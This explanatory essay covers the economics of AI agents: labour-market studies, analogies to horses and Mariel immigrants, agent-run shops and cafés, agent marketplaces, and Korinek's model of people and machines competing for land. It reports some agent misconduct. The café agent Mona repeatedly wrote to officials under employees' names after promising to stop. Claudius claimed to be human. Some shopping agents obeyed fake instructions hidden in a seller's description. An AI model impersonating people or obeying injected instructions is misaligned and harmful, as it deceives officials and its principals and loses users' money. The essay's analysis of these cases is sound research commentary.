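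Researchers studying chatbot use at work found no average effect on earnings or recorded hours, and their estimates rule out effects larger than 2%. This was true even for people who used chatbots every day or reported saving a lot of time. But where employers promoted chatbots, about 17% of users had taken on new tasks, such as checking what the AI had written. Users were also more likely to move into other occupations, often better-paid ones, but too few did so to affect average earnings.

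Young people's employment in exposed occupations also fell in Denmark, where the survey made it possible to compare employers. Firms that encouraged the use of chatbots did not cut back on young workers any more than firms that didn't. This weakens the case that AI is already replacing beginners, since one would then expect the decline to be steepest at the firms that had adopted it.

Comparing firms that use chatbots with firms that don't can miss hiring cuts that AI causes at the firms without them. Such a firm might stop hiring trainees because it expects AI to do their work in two years, or it might hire fewer people because it lost customers to a rival that uses AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues raise both kinds of problem with studies of this type. The Danish data also end in December 2024, when people mostly used AI by asking a chatbot questions and very few offices had systems that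 could work alone for hours.

In mid-2026, Rost and Stephany asked managers at 1,435 German firms how AI would affect their hiring over the next two years. On average, the managers expected to hire fewer beginners and fewer experienced workers, with a larger reduction for beginners. They were also asked to imagine needing extra staff. Those told that the work was routine were more willing to use AI instead of hiring a beginner than those told that it needed judgement, by about half a point on a five-point scale. These are only stated intentions, and managers who expected "slightly" fewer hires may have had very different numbers in mind.

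New jobs may also take longer to appear than job losses, according to *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, which uses American data that separate existing businesses from new ones. If AI lets a few people start firms that once needed fifty, the new jobs will appear in companies too new and small for the ADP sample to represent well.

All this research has two limits that more data of the same kind wouldn't remove. First, the machines could do only part of what people do. A German school-leaver who couldn't get a factory job could look for one in business services, because the robots that welded car doors couldn't do office work. If an AI agent could do both jobs, she wouldn't have that alternative. Second, every robot and chatbot in these studies belonged to a person or a company, so the profits went to people. Nobody has been able to measure what happens to wages, or to anything else, when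 the machines keep the money. For that we have to rely on analogies, and the two most useful are to horses and immigrants.

### Horses and tractors

The economist Wassily Leontief predicted in 1983 that people would lose their place as the most important factor of production, just as horses had when tractors arrived. Korinek (2019) quotes this prediction in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*.

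Once tractors could do the work of horses more cheaply, farmers sold their horses or didn't replace them when they died. The number of horses and mules on American farms fell from more than 20 million in the 1910s to about 3 million by 1960. Farms became far more productive over the same period, but horses had no claim on the gains because they can't own property.

Unlike horses, people can own assets, so a driver who loses her job to self-driving lorries gets some of the gain back if her pension fund holds shares in the company that makes them. People can also vote for taxes and benefits, while a horse depended on the goodwill of an owner who no longer needed it. But these protections are uneven, and someone with no savings in a country that gives the unemployed nothing is in a position much closer to the horse's.

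The horse analogy also applies less to unowned AI agents than it seems to. Farmers owned the tractors and sold the larger harvest. If the tractors had belonged to no one and had kept the harvest for themselves, the horses would have fared the same, but the farmers would have been ruined. So the horses' loss shows what AI labour could do to people who live only on wages. Unowned agents could also take income from people who would otherwise have owned the machines, as the tractors would have done to the farmers in this hypothetical case.

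### Immigrants and the Mariel boatlift

Immigrants resemble unowned AI agents more closely than any machine so far has, because they compete with local workers and keep what they earn. They therefore affect wages in two opposite ways. An immigrant who takes a job in a restaurant kitchen adds to the supply of kitchen workers, which pushes their pay down. When she spends her wages on rent, groceries and haircuts, she adds to the demand for other people's work, which pushes pay up.

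The overall effect is hard to measure because immigrants usually go where jobs are plentiful. The Mariel boatlift came close to a natural experiment. About 125,000 Cubans sailed to Florida between April and October 1980, after Fidel Castro allowed people to leave from the port of Mariel. Many settled in Miami for reasons that had little to do with its job market, and they increased the city's labour force by about 7%.

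Card (1990), in *The Impact of the Mariel Boatlift on the Miami Labor Market*, compared Miami with Atlanta, Houston, Los Angeles and Tampa. He found that the boatlift had practically no effect on the wages or unemployment of less-skilled workers, even among Cubans who were already in Miami. The city had absorbed the newcomers within a few years at most.

Borjas (2017) disagreed with Card in *The Wage Impact of the Marielitos*. Most of the new arrivals hadn't finished high school, so he looked only at non-Hispanic men of working age without a high school diploma, the group most likely to compete with them. These men's wages fell by 10% to 30% relative to those in other cities. If he is right, Card missed a severe loss among the workers most like the newcomers because he studied a broader group.

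But Borjas's group included only about twenty men a year in one of the surveys he used. *The Labor Market Effects of a Refugee Wave* (Peri and Yasenov, 2019) included women and a wider range of non-Cuban workers without a diploma, compared Miami with a weighted mix of other cities, and found no significant fall in wages. *The Labor Market Effects of Refugee Waves* (Clemens and Hunt, 2019) offers a possible explanation for Borjas's result. In 1980 the survey began to include more Black men in Miami, who earned less on average than other men without a diploma, so the group's average wage would have dropped even if nobody's pay had changed. Borjas replied that a fall remains when he adjusts for race. The evidence favours a small average effect, but with so few people in the data, nobody can rule out a loss for the workers who were easiest to replace.

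The effect on housing is clearer. Saiz (2003), in *Room in the Kitchen for the Melting Pot*, found that rents rose 8% to 11% more in Miami than in comparable cities between 1979 and 1981. Tenants whose wages hadn't changed were therefore poorer, and their landlords were richer. AI agents that no one owns could similarly hurt people by bidding up the price of land or energy, even if they took no jobs.

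The most obvious difference between AI agents and the Mariel Cubans is how fast their numbers can grow. When the Mariel Cubans increased Miami's workforce by 7%, employers had time to open workshops and restaurants that needed more staff. The number of AI agents could grow as fast as someone can supply chips and electricity for new copies, and the increase could exceed 700%.

AI agents would also buy different things from immigrants. Immigrants need homes, food and schools, and local people supply much of this. If an AI agent earns $100 and spends $90 of it on chips and electricity, the money creates work mainly in chip factories and power stations, where other AI agents may do most of the work. Korinek treats investment as what machines consume. By his figures, machines absorbed 18% of American spending in 2018 and human consumption 68%. If unowned agents spent their earnings mostly on more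 machines, the mach

s' share would grow, and the agents' spending would do much less for human workers than immigrants' spending did in Miami, where it helped to protect wages.

Miami's residents also had some control over how many people came, because they were citizens of a country that could negotiate. The United States and Cuba agreed to end the boatlift after about six months. To slow the arrival of AI agents, a government would have to limit chips or copying, possibly while other countries let the number of agents grow.

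## How AI agents perform in markets today

An unowned AI agent would have to earn its running costs, because no owner would cover its losses. Nearly all the agents that researchers have put into markets so far act for a person or company that supplies the money and keeps whatever is left. Experiments with these agents still give some idea of how well agents run a business, who loses when they bargain, and what happens to prices when they compete.

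### Running a shop

In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents in real businesses, built the equipment and stocked the fridge. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the products, set prices and dealt with customers over the office messaging system. Claudius was told that it owned a vending machine and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero, according to the instructions Willison quotes in *Project Vend*.

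The first version of Anthropic's shopkeeping agent used Claude Sonnet 3.7 and lost money. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and it once claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. The second version used Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, could always see what it had paid for its stock, and had to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. It expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive, which helped less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but this agent approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them.

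People still stocked the shelves, approved purchases and got the agents out of bad deals. The agents were ready to sign an onion contract that would have broken a 1958 US law, until an employee told them about the law. Anthropic also let Wall Street Journal reporters test a machine in their newsroom. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) recounts that the reporters manipulated it into giving away its whole stock, and it went bankrupt. Anthropic's report doesn't mention charging the shop for computing or for the people who stocked it, so we can't tell from the profits whether Claudius could have covered its own costs.

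Andon Labs has since opened larger businesses. In San Francisco it gave an agent called Luna, which runs on Claude, $100,000 and a shop that rents for $7,500 a month. After four months Luna was down $62,000, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, which relays a New York Times report. At that rate the money would last between six and seven months, although some of it was probably spent on setting up. Luna estimated that the shop needed about $500 a day to break even, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which relays a Bloomberg report. Rent accounts for half of that. Luna also approved every request for time off, including some that left nobody to open the shop.

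The Stockholm café that Andon Labs opened in April 2026 has done no better. Its agent, Mona, runs on Google's Gemini. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reported that in about a month it took $5,700 in sales and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget. The purchases included 6,000 napkins, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. In November, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days the fees for running the AI model matched or exceeded its revenue. On those days the café had no revenue left to pay for coffee, baristas or premises.

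A café is a hard test, though, because it needs premises and baristas, which an agent selling translations or software online would not. Andon Labs also opened these businesses more to find out where agents fail than to make money. The results are good evidence that current agents can't run a physical shop unaided, but much weaker evidence about whether one could support itself online.

### Who controls the money

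Fortune (2026) reports that Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, describes these businesses as having zero human "decision-makers". The agents do make most of the daily decisions. Mona advertised for baristas, read applications, interviewed applicants by phone and hired two.

Andon Labs controls everything the agents depend on. It signed the lease for Luna's shop, supplied the money and says it monitors every interaction, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). The shop's staff are legally employees of Andon Labs, and if Luna cancels a shift, people at the company sort out the pay. Luna told Sherwood News that Andon Labs also runs the computers it works on. Luna has a lot of discretion but is still an owned AI agent, because the company could end the business in an afternoon by switching off the software or cancelling the debit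 card.

Mona's difficulties in Sweden suggest that an unowned agent would need help from people even if it had money. Swedish businesses rely on BankID, a digital identity system that Mona couldn't use. According to tportal's *Kafićem u Stockholmu upravlja AI*, it therefore picked suppliers that didn't ask for identification, and signed a three-year electricity contract without comparing prices. It had to ask people to help register the business and file its taxes. When it applied for an alcohol licence, it wrote to officials under the names of Andon Labs employees because it thought the officials would take a real person more seriously. It promised to stop, then did it again under another employee's name. Identity checks do hold agents back, but only if the official who receives the email carries them out.

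An agent has at least once bought something for itself. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a trading experiment among the company's staff, an employee told her agent it could spend up to $5 on a present for itself. The agent bought 19 ping-pong balls for $3, and they are now in Anthropic's office.

### Competing for work

The nearest thing to a market of agents working for themselves is a simulation. Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2025), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, built an imitation of an online freelance platform called AI-Work. In each round an agent either bids for jobs or gives up that round's income to train. It can see who won earlier jobs and everyone's reputation, but not what rivals bid or how skilled they really are. Apart from some random noise, the platform ranks bids by

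score = q^0.6 / x^0.4

where q is the agent's reputation for that kind of work and x is its bid as a fraction of the customer's budget. Halving a bid raises the score by about 32%, as much as a 59% better reputation would.

Eight language models competed with two simple programs that followed fixed rules. There were 100 rounds with 16 jobs in each, and no agent could do more than three jobs at once. These are some of the results, averaged over ten runs:

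| Agent | Market share | Average winning bid, as a share of the budget | Reputation (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15.0% | 55% | 3.34 |
| GPT-5 | 14.2% | 74% | 2.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.9% | 73% | 3.36 |
| "Greedy" fixed rule | 5.2% | 80% | 3.33 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.7% | 86% | 2.68 |

A good reputation didn't guarantee work. The greedy program, which bid for the jobs with the largest budgets, had almost the same reputation as GPT-OSS-120B but about a third of its market share. GPT-OSS-120B won its larger share mainly by being cheap.

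Chiu and colleagues then identified three kinds of reasoning that helped: judging one's own abilities accurately, working out what rivals are doing, and planning over many rounds. To test whether these caused success, they prompted some GPT-5 agents to reason in all three ways and gave others standard prompts. The first group won 14.3% of the market per agent, against 9.7% and 9.3% for two standard methods. When the researchers switched the three parts of the prompt on and off, accurate self-assessment mattered most. It raised average market share from 10.2% to 14.8%, while each of the other two added about three percentage points. The results don't really support the claim in the conference abstract of *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* that reputations also improved. The specially prompted agents had an average reputation of 2.83 out of 5, between the 2.97 and 2.79 of the two comparison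 groups.

The platform's rules had a large effect on pay. When the platform published the previous round's winning prices, agents undercut each other, and late in the simulation the average winning bid was 61% of the budget instead of 71%. Work also became concentrated, because one agent can do many jobs at once. Chiu and colleagues measured this concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone gets the same amount and close to 1 when one participant gets everything. In a test with 100 agents that acted at random, the coefficient was 0.70 with one kind of work and 0.24 with 64 kinds, since agents could then specialise.

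AI-Work leaves out the cost of computing, so an agent that bids almost nothing still makes a profit. In a real market, an agent would lose money on jobs priced below its running costs, and GPT-OSS-120B's discounts might have bankrupted it. AI-Work also had no human participants. These price cuts would have hurt people sooner than agents, because a person has to earn enough to live on and may need far more per job than an agent costs to run.

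### Cheaper deals, and who gets the better of them

Finding a trading partner, haggling and checking what one is buying all take time and money. Economists call these transaction costs. Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that companies exist largely because organising work inside a firm is often cheaper than buying each piece of it on the market. Some economists now describe a "Coasean singularity", in which AI agents almost eliminate these costs. People could then make many deals that aren't worth the trouble today.

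In Project Deal, a small experiment in December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each employee then got an agent with a $100 budget, and the agents traded with no further human involvement. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, though one agent bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already had. Of the participants who answered, 46% said they would pay for such a service.

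Microsoft researchers tested the idea on a larger scale with simulated customers. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, had up to 100 agents shop on behalf of customers and 300 agents sell on behalf of businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. A customer's gain from a purchase was

gain = value × fit − price

where fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, and value is twice the average price of the items. If a meal usually costs $10, an agent that finds the right one for $9 earns its customer $11. If the restaurant lacks the parking the customer asked for, the customer loses $9.

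When the researchers gave each shopping agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. The agents did worse with an ordinary search, though the leading models still beat a rule of buying from the cheapest business with the right menu. Customers' total gain also fell when agents received 100 search results instead of three, by 4% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4.

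Part of the reason is that agents tended to accept the first offer. Depending on the model, they chose it 60% to 100% of the time, and they hardly ever chose the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of replying first at 10 to 30 times, although it was smallest, at about 4.5 times, when GPT-4.1 hired contractors. A business in such a market would gain more from faster computers than from better food. These models are about a year old, and newer ones may wait for more offers, but an AI seller that replies within a second at any hour would still beat a person who checks messages only occasionally.

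Some agents were also much easier to cheat than others. When a restaurant hid fake instructions in its description, GPT-4o and two small open models often sent the restaurant all of their customers' money, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected.

If agents differ this much, it matters who can afford a good one. Researchers have started to call unequal access to capable agents "agentic inequality", and Project Deal measured a version of it. Anthropic ran three markets in addition to the one whose deals counted, using the same people and goods. In two of them, it randomly gave each person either Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model, or the much smaller Haiku 4.5. People with Opus made about two more deals each. On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more and paid $2.45 less when buying. The median price was $12. Opus sold one broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold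 it to the same buyer for $38.

People with the weaker agent mostly didn't notice. They rated their deals just as fair as people with the stronger agent did, and of the 28 who had Opus in one of these markets and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them. People who don't know they are getting worse deals have no reason to switch agents or complain. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no measurable difference, so people couldn't make up for a weak agent with better instructions. The participants were colleagues trading things like ping-pong balls, and strangers with more at stake might behave differently.

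In Project Vend, people bargained with an agent directly, which nobody did in Project Deal, and they usually won. The agent, Claudius, gave them discounts, free goods and, in the newsroom, everything it had. Anthropic suspects this happened because it trains its models to be helpful, so they do business like a friend who wants to be nice. If that's right, the result is weak evidence of how agents that keep what they earn would behave. An agent that had to cover its own running costs would have good reason to be less generous, and those that stayed generous would run out of money.

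### Keeping prices high

Agents can also cost customers money if they learn to avoid competing on price. In the standard demonstration, *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues had simple learning programs set prices against each other in a simulated market. The programs started with no information about the market, couldn't communicate, and learned only from the profits they earned at different prices. After hundreds of thousands of rounds, two competing programs typically captured most of the extra profit that a monopoly would have made over normal competition. They had learned to punish price cuts. If one lowered its price, the other did too, and then both gradually raised their prices again. With more sellers, prices were lower but still above the competitive level.

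There is some evidence of this outside the laboratory. Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations around 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used sudden changes in stations' pricing to infer which had adopted it. Profit margins rose at stations that had competitors nearby, but not at stations with a local monopoly. Where there were just two stations, margins rose only if both had adopted the software. Better demand prediction should have raised the monopolists' margins too, so weaker competition is the more likely explanation.

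AI-Work seems to be evidence against collusion, since its agents cut their prices when they could see what others had charged. But ten agents competing for 100 rounds have less chance to learn to keep prices high than two programs competing for hundreds of thousands of rounds, and AI-Work's agents couldn't talk to each other. Chiu and colleagues mention other experiments in which language models colluded and some in which they started price wars.

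High prices also attract new competitors. Opening a rival petrol station takes years, but someone can start another copy of an AI agent in minutes. Collusion would last longer if the agents needed something newcomers couldn't easily get, such as scarce chips or a long record of satisfied customers. The petrol stations' extra profit went to their owners, whereas agents without owners would keep theirs.

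## Dividing land, energy and other scarce resources between people and AI agents

An AI agent that keeps its profits can spend them on land and electricity, which people need too. Restrepo's argument that workers as a group can't lose from AI mostly leaves out this competition. In Korinek's model, which focuses on it, the economy can keep growing while the number of people it supports falls to zero.

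### One model for people and machines

Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, treats the resources used by people and machines alike, although economists usually count people's use as consumption and machines' use as investment. In this account, both absorb resources, such as food and housing for people and chips and electricity for machines. Both also supply labour, and both multiply when they earn more than they need to maintain themselves.

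The title refers to Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population tends to grow until scarcity stops it. Eden and Kuruc (2023) trace this worry to decreasing returns. If land is fixed, doubling the number of workers less than doubles output.

The simplest version of Korinek's model has a single product, which people and machines both live on. Its production equation is

Y = T^α × (A_h L_h + A_m L_m)^(1−α)

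where Y is output, T is a fixed resource such as land, L_h and L_m are the amounts of human and machine labour, and A_h and A_m are how productive each kind of labour is. Human and machine labour simply add up, so enough machine labour can replace any amount of human labour. In a competitive market, α is the share of output that landowners receive as rent. If α is ½, doubling all labour raises output by only about 41%, because twice as many workers share the same land.

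People and machines each have a subsistence level, s_h and s_m. A population that gets more than this per head grows, and one that gets less shrinks. Both stay the same size when

s_h L_h + s_m L_m = Y

and each gets just enough to maintain itself. Many combinations of people and machines satisfy this equation. The efficient ones form what Korinek calls a frontier, along which supporting more people means supporting fewer machines. Where an economy ends up on the frontier depends on who gets the rent.

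Some machines can help the land support more people. This happens if

(1−α) × A_m / s_m > A_h / s_h

The left side is a machine's productivity per unit of upkeep, reduced because a machine without land has to cover its upkeep from its labour alone, while people also receive rent. If α is ½ and a machine costs as much to maintain as a person, it has to be more than twice as productive as a person before people gain from having it around.

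All this assumes that AI agents would gather resources and use them to multiply. Korinek and Stiglitz (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, defend the assumption with Stephen Omohundro's argument that whatever a system's goal is, the goal is easier to reach if the system preserves itself, improves itself and accumulates resources. Part of this has some experimental support. In *AI Agent Economics* (2026), agents that needed energy to keep running produced things, traded and negotiated over access to opportunities, although nobody had told them to do business. But the researchers had designed the scarcity, and an agent that gathers energy to keep running may not spend a surplus on copies of itself.

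### A worked case

Let α be ½, and let T, A_h, s_h and s_m all be 1, so a person and a machine need the same amount to maintain themselves. Let a machine be four times as productive as a person, so A_m is 4. Output is then the square root of L_h + 4L_m. A unit of people could be a million people or a whole country.

Without machines, output must equal both the number of people and the square root of that number. Apart from zero, only 1 equals its own square root, so the land supports 1 unit of people. Half of their income comes from wages and half from rent.

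Now suppose machines arrive and people keep all the rent. Machines multiply until each earns only its upkeep of 1. A machine's marginal product is 2/Y, so they stop multiplying when output Y is 2. Each unit of people or machines needs 1 unit of output, so the two must add up to 2. Output is also the square root of L_h + 4L_m, so L_h + 4L_m must be 4. The solution is 0.67 units of machines and 1.33 units of people.

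The same equations give the result for other ways of dividing the rent:

| Who receives the rent | People | Machines | Output | Wage per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (no machines exist) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| People | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2 | 0.25 |
| People and machines, half each | 0.93 | 2.18 | 3.11 | 0.16 |
| Machines | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0.13 |

When machines receive half the rent, the land supports fewer people than it did without machines, even though output has tripled. For the population to match its level without machines, people need about 56% of the rent. A person needs 1 unit of income to survive, and wages are below that in all of these cases. Machines lower wages further, so any gain people get from machines comes from owning the land.

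In this model, output is highest when there are no people. Korinek argues that an economy does not need people to buy its products. Machines can produce chips and electricity for other machines, and the model economy works well that way.

### Emancipated but broke

Korinek calls the case with 1.33 units of people the human maximum, because no other arrangement supports more people. He says it can exist under two very different legal systems. People may own the machines, collect their earnings and pay for their upkeep, or the machines may belong to no one and keep their own wages, which only just cover their upkeep. Korinek describes the unowned machines as "emancipated but broke". The land supports the same number of people under both systems, so people lose nothing if the machines are unowned, provided the machines never acquire land.

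But unowned agents probably wouldn't stay poor. The first machine to enter an economy of people earns 2 and needs only 1 for upkeep. If it has an owner, the owner gets the surplus. Otherwise, the machine can spend the surplus on a copy of itself, and enough copies will push machine wages down to upkeep. Or it can save up to buy land and collect rent for as long as it keeps the land. Being unowned is harmless in the human maximum only because the model assumes that agents don't save up and buy land.

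*Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (Korinek, 2018) lists several lawful ways machines could get a larger share of resources. They might start out with property, be more productive than people, or be more patient and save more. They might also use superior intelligence or force to take resources, which depends on whether they would respect human property at all.

### When people survive in the long run

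In the worked case a machine is always four times as productive as a person. Korinek's long-run result concerns machines that keep improving. He concludes that the human wage and the number of people both fall towards zero unless at least one of three things is true:

1. People stay at the human maximum, which means that machines have no property rights.
2. Machines have no use for any of the fixed resources that go into the things people consume.
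3. Human labour is essential for making something that machines can't do without.

The model is available mainly as slides from talks, which include this result but no proof. That makes it harder to tell how much the result depends on assumptions Korinek didn't state.

The condition that machines hold no property seems stricter than necessary, at least in the version with one product. Suppose machines become 100 times as productive as people instead of four times. If people keep half the rent, the land supports almost 19 units of people, compared with 1 unit without machines. Only about 2% of the rent would support as many people as there would be without machines. The number of people falls towards zero only if their share of the land shrinks faster than machines improve. Korinek's result therefore presumably depends on the assumption that machines with property rights would end up with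 nearly all the land.

The one-product version makes people look better off, though, because in it they can live on anything the machines make. If machines mostly made chips and people needed houses, a small share of the rent might not buy much housing.

Denying agents property also doesn't stop them from using up resources. Korinek gives the example of technology companies, which spend heavily on improving themselves and build up wealth while their shareholders have little control. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models an economy in which the resources that AI agents absorb come directly out of human consumption and investment. The agents in that model chase targets that are easy to measure and take shortcuts that nobody has checked, which an owned agent could also do. The model also has a stable outcome, in which agents produce enough to cover the resources they use and support a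 large increase in human consumption.

At first, AI systems may need little of what people need. Korinek and Stiglitz expect them to begin by bidding for things that matter little to most people, such as silicon. People as a group would then gain from cheap AI labour, and those who own something the AI systems need, such as programming skills or intellectual property, would gain most. Later, as the AI systems multiply, they would compete with people for land and energy and raise the prices of both.

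How much later depends partly on how much energy is available. Korinek and Stiglitz think AI might remove one resource limit after another, and they estimate that people use about 0.1% of the energy that the earth receives from the sun. Energy use could therefore grow about a thousandfold before it matched what the sun supplies, which would take about 20 years if it doubled every two years. Energy from space would postpone the limit further, but it wouldn't free up land for tenants if their city had already leased it to data centres.

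*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes an imagined scenario in which covering farmland with solar panels for machines becomes more profitable than growing food in more and more regions, until most people starve. Whether this would happen depends heavily on the price of food. Suppose a field earns $500 a year from wheat and $2,000 from solar panels. As farmers switch to panels, wheat becomes scarce and its price rises. Once a field of wheat also earns $2,000, farmers have a reason to stop switching. People who own land or shares may be able to pay the higher price for food, but people with only a falling wage may not, and the market would not protect them.

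**Machines need human labour.** Today people build power stations, repair chip factories and, as the café in Stockholm showed, fill in forms. If a task is essential and only people can do it, adding more machines makes those people's work more valuable, just as wages rise in Korinek and Suh's model while machines still can't do some tasks.

This protection lasts only as long as machines can't learn the task. In 2018, Korinek gave programmers as an example of workers whose pay was rising because AI needed them so much. AI agents now do some of that programming. Essential work may also require very few people. If AI agents needed humans only to repair undersea cables, the repairers could become extremely rich, but everyone else would depend on what the repairers bought or gave away.

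*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) provides the most recent formal support for this condition. In their model, copies of an AI system share the same software and computers, so a single fault can bring down many at once, and people help to restore them. If AI systems can't recover without this help, they can't drive people to extinction. As the human population shrinks, fewer people are left to restore the AI systems, so the next failures reduce the number of systems and the harm they do.

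But once AI systems can do enough of their own repairs, they gain nothing by helping people, even if people reward helpful systems with perfect accuracy. Lo and Zhao also find that people can decline even while AI systems help them, because the help may be too small. Their model isn't based on data, and its guarantee depends on their assumptions about how AI harms people. Still, it gives a reason to watch whether AI systems can repair and restart themselves, as well as whether they can do paid work.

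### Would people keep the land?

People own nearly all scarce resources today, and that may be enough to keep them safe. The economist Robert Murphy argued this in reply to an early version of the worry about autonomous AI. In Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?* (2016), the blogger Scott Alexander imagined one company that turns steel into mining robots and another that uses mining robots to produce steel. They could trade with each other and expand forever without a human customer. Murphy answered in FEE's *No, Robot Overlords Will Not Take Over* (2016) that robots can't make endless copies without human approval if humans own the raw materials. The machines would control only what they had earned by providing goods and services to the original owners.

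Murphy (2016) repeated the argument in a blog post, *Mises Defeats the Robot Overlords*. A reader asked why very efficient robots couldn't earn enough to buy all the land and materials, leaving people on the margins without anyone breaking a law. Murphy replied that this couldn't happen by accident, because someone would first have to free the robots on purpose, as some slave owners freed slaves. This fairly answers the fear that the economy might slip out of human control without anyone deciding it should. But it doesn't answer the reader's question, because robots freed on purpose could still buy the land.

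Korinek and Stiglitz give two reasons to expect people to sell land to AI systems. People may be less patient than AI systems, and AI systems may earn more from the land and so pay more for it. Suppose a woman's field earns her $1,000 a year, and an AI agent could make $3,000 a year from it. At an interest rate of 5%, the field is worth $20,000 to her and $60,000 to the agent. If she sells it to the agent for $40,000, both are better off, and she can invest the money and receive $2,000 a year.

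So selling isn't a loss unless she spends the $40,000, or invests it badly and the price of food and housing rises faster than her savings. Her children, who had no say in the sale, may lose as well. If people sold 2% of their remaining land each year and spent the proceeds, they would have about half of their original land after 35 years and 13% after a century. Every sale would be voluntary, and it might be hard to blame the loss on any one of them.

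Korinek and Stiglitz suggest forbidding people from transferring their share of scarce resources to AI systems. People could then keep using their share, whatever its price, in a kind of human "reservation". Energy is used up, so people would need permanent rights to a regular supply. The alternative is to give people a regular income that rises with the price of the resources.

Such a ban would cost the woman with the field her $40,000, though a law that let her lease the field to the agent would give her much of the benefit without the land passing permanently to the agent. The ban would do nothing for her neighbour, who rents a flat and owns no land. People as a group start out owning the land, but many individuals have none, and they would need a share of it, or of the taxes on its rent, before they could benefit. Korinek and Stiglitz also note that the idea assumes very intelligent AI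 systems wouldn't override human property rights.

### Do newcomers make the people already there richer?

Matthew Barnett, who favours legal rights for AI agents, thinks the Malthusian worry leaves out what newcomers contribute. More workers mean more inventions, larger markets and more opportunities to trade, and he says that in most economic models the existing population often benefits. He expects people to have a smaller share of the world's wealth but a higher standard of living. He also thinks property rights would slow the growth in AI numbers, because scarce resources would become more expensive, making it less worthwhile to add another agent.

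The worked case supports him as far as landowners are concerned. When machines arrive and people keep all the land, the total rent doubles from 0.5 to 1 and the land supports a third more people. Trade helps even if people own only half the land. Their half would support 0.5 units of people if they had nothing to do with the machines, but it supports 0.93 with trade.

It doesn't support Barnett's view for people who own only their labour, since their wage falls from 0.50 to 0.25. Barnett himself says that population growth especially benefits those who own capital, as the Mariel boatlift benefited Miami's landlords.

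Innovation could make his argument hold for workers too. Korinek's production equation leaves out AI agents that invent better crops or cheaper ways to build houses. If such inventions raised human productivity fast enough, wages might rise despite the competition. Nobody knows whether they would, and the answer may vary by good, since research can make medicine much cheaper but mostly can't do the same for a flat in a city centre.

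Barnett is right that high prices slow population growth. They do so in Korinek's model too, where machines stop multiplying when the newest one earns just enough to cover its own cost. But by then machines have already bid the price of land up to the most they can afford. High prices also slow growth only if an agent or its creators pay for everything it uses. If new agents could claim public benefits, taxpayers would cover part of the cost, and high prices would slow growth less.

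He adds that the same argument would also count against human population growth. At 1% a year, the human population would be more than 10^43 times larger after 10,000 years, and people would run out of resources even without AI. That's true, but people would have centuries to notice the problem, and in practice human populations have behaved very differently.

### Does population follow income?

Malthus was wrong about people. According to ACOUP's *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025), he wrote in Britain when death rates had begun to fall but birth rates hadn't, and he mistook a temporary burst of growth for a general rule. World population will probably peak at around 10.5 billion later this century, and farmers can already grow enough food for that many. Naked Capitalism's *How Declining Population Growth Might Portend a Future of Increasing Resource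 Scarcity* (2023) reports that the population tripled over 50 years, to about 7.5 billion, while farmland grew by only about 10%, because agricultural productivity more than doubled.

Korinek and Stiglitz accept this history. They attribute the escape from Malthus to rising productivity and people choosing to have fewer children. Neither necessarily limits AI. Families had reasons to want fewer children, but an AI agent that can pay for another copy may have no reason to stop copying itself. Better technology helps people too, but human biology changes slowly, so a person needs about as much food as ever, while computing power keeps getting cheaper. Korinek and Stiglitz therefore expect AI agents to outcompete people for resources unless someone intervenes.

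They think the human population could decline without anyone starving, because more couples would feel they couldn't afford children, given the cost of space and education. That is plausible in an expensive city, but the link between income and family size is more complicated than the model assumes. People in rich countries have fewer children than people in poor ones, so it would be a mistake to read the 1.33 units of people in the worked case as a prediction that AI would cause a baby boom.

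In slides from 2019, Korinek treats the Malthusian rule for people as only one of three possibilities, and considers it relevant to less developed countries. The others are that the population grows at a rate unrelated to income, and that spending on people raises their skills rather than their number. *Socio-Economic Model of AI Agents* (2025) holds the human population and total resources constant while the number of AI agents grows steadily.

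If the number of people in the worked case stays constant at 1 unit, the danger remains but becomes a loss of income. Each person has an income of 1 without machines. With machines, each gets 1.25 if people receive all the rent, about 0.94 if they receive half, and about 0.12 if they receive none. People with no land still get only about an eighth of what they need to live. The loss comes from the Malthusian assumption about machines, that they multiply as long as another copy can pay for itself.

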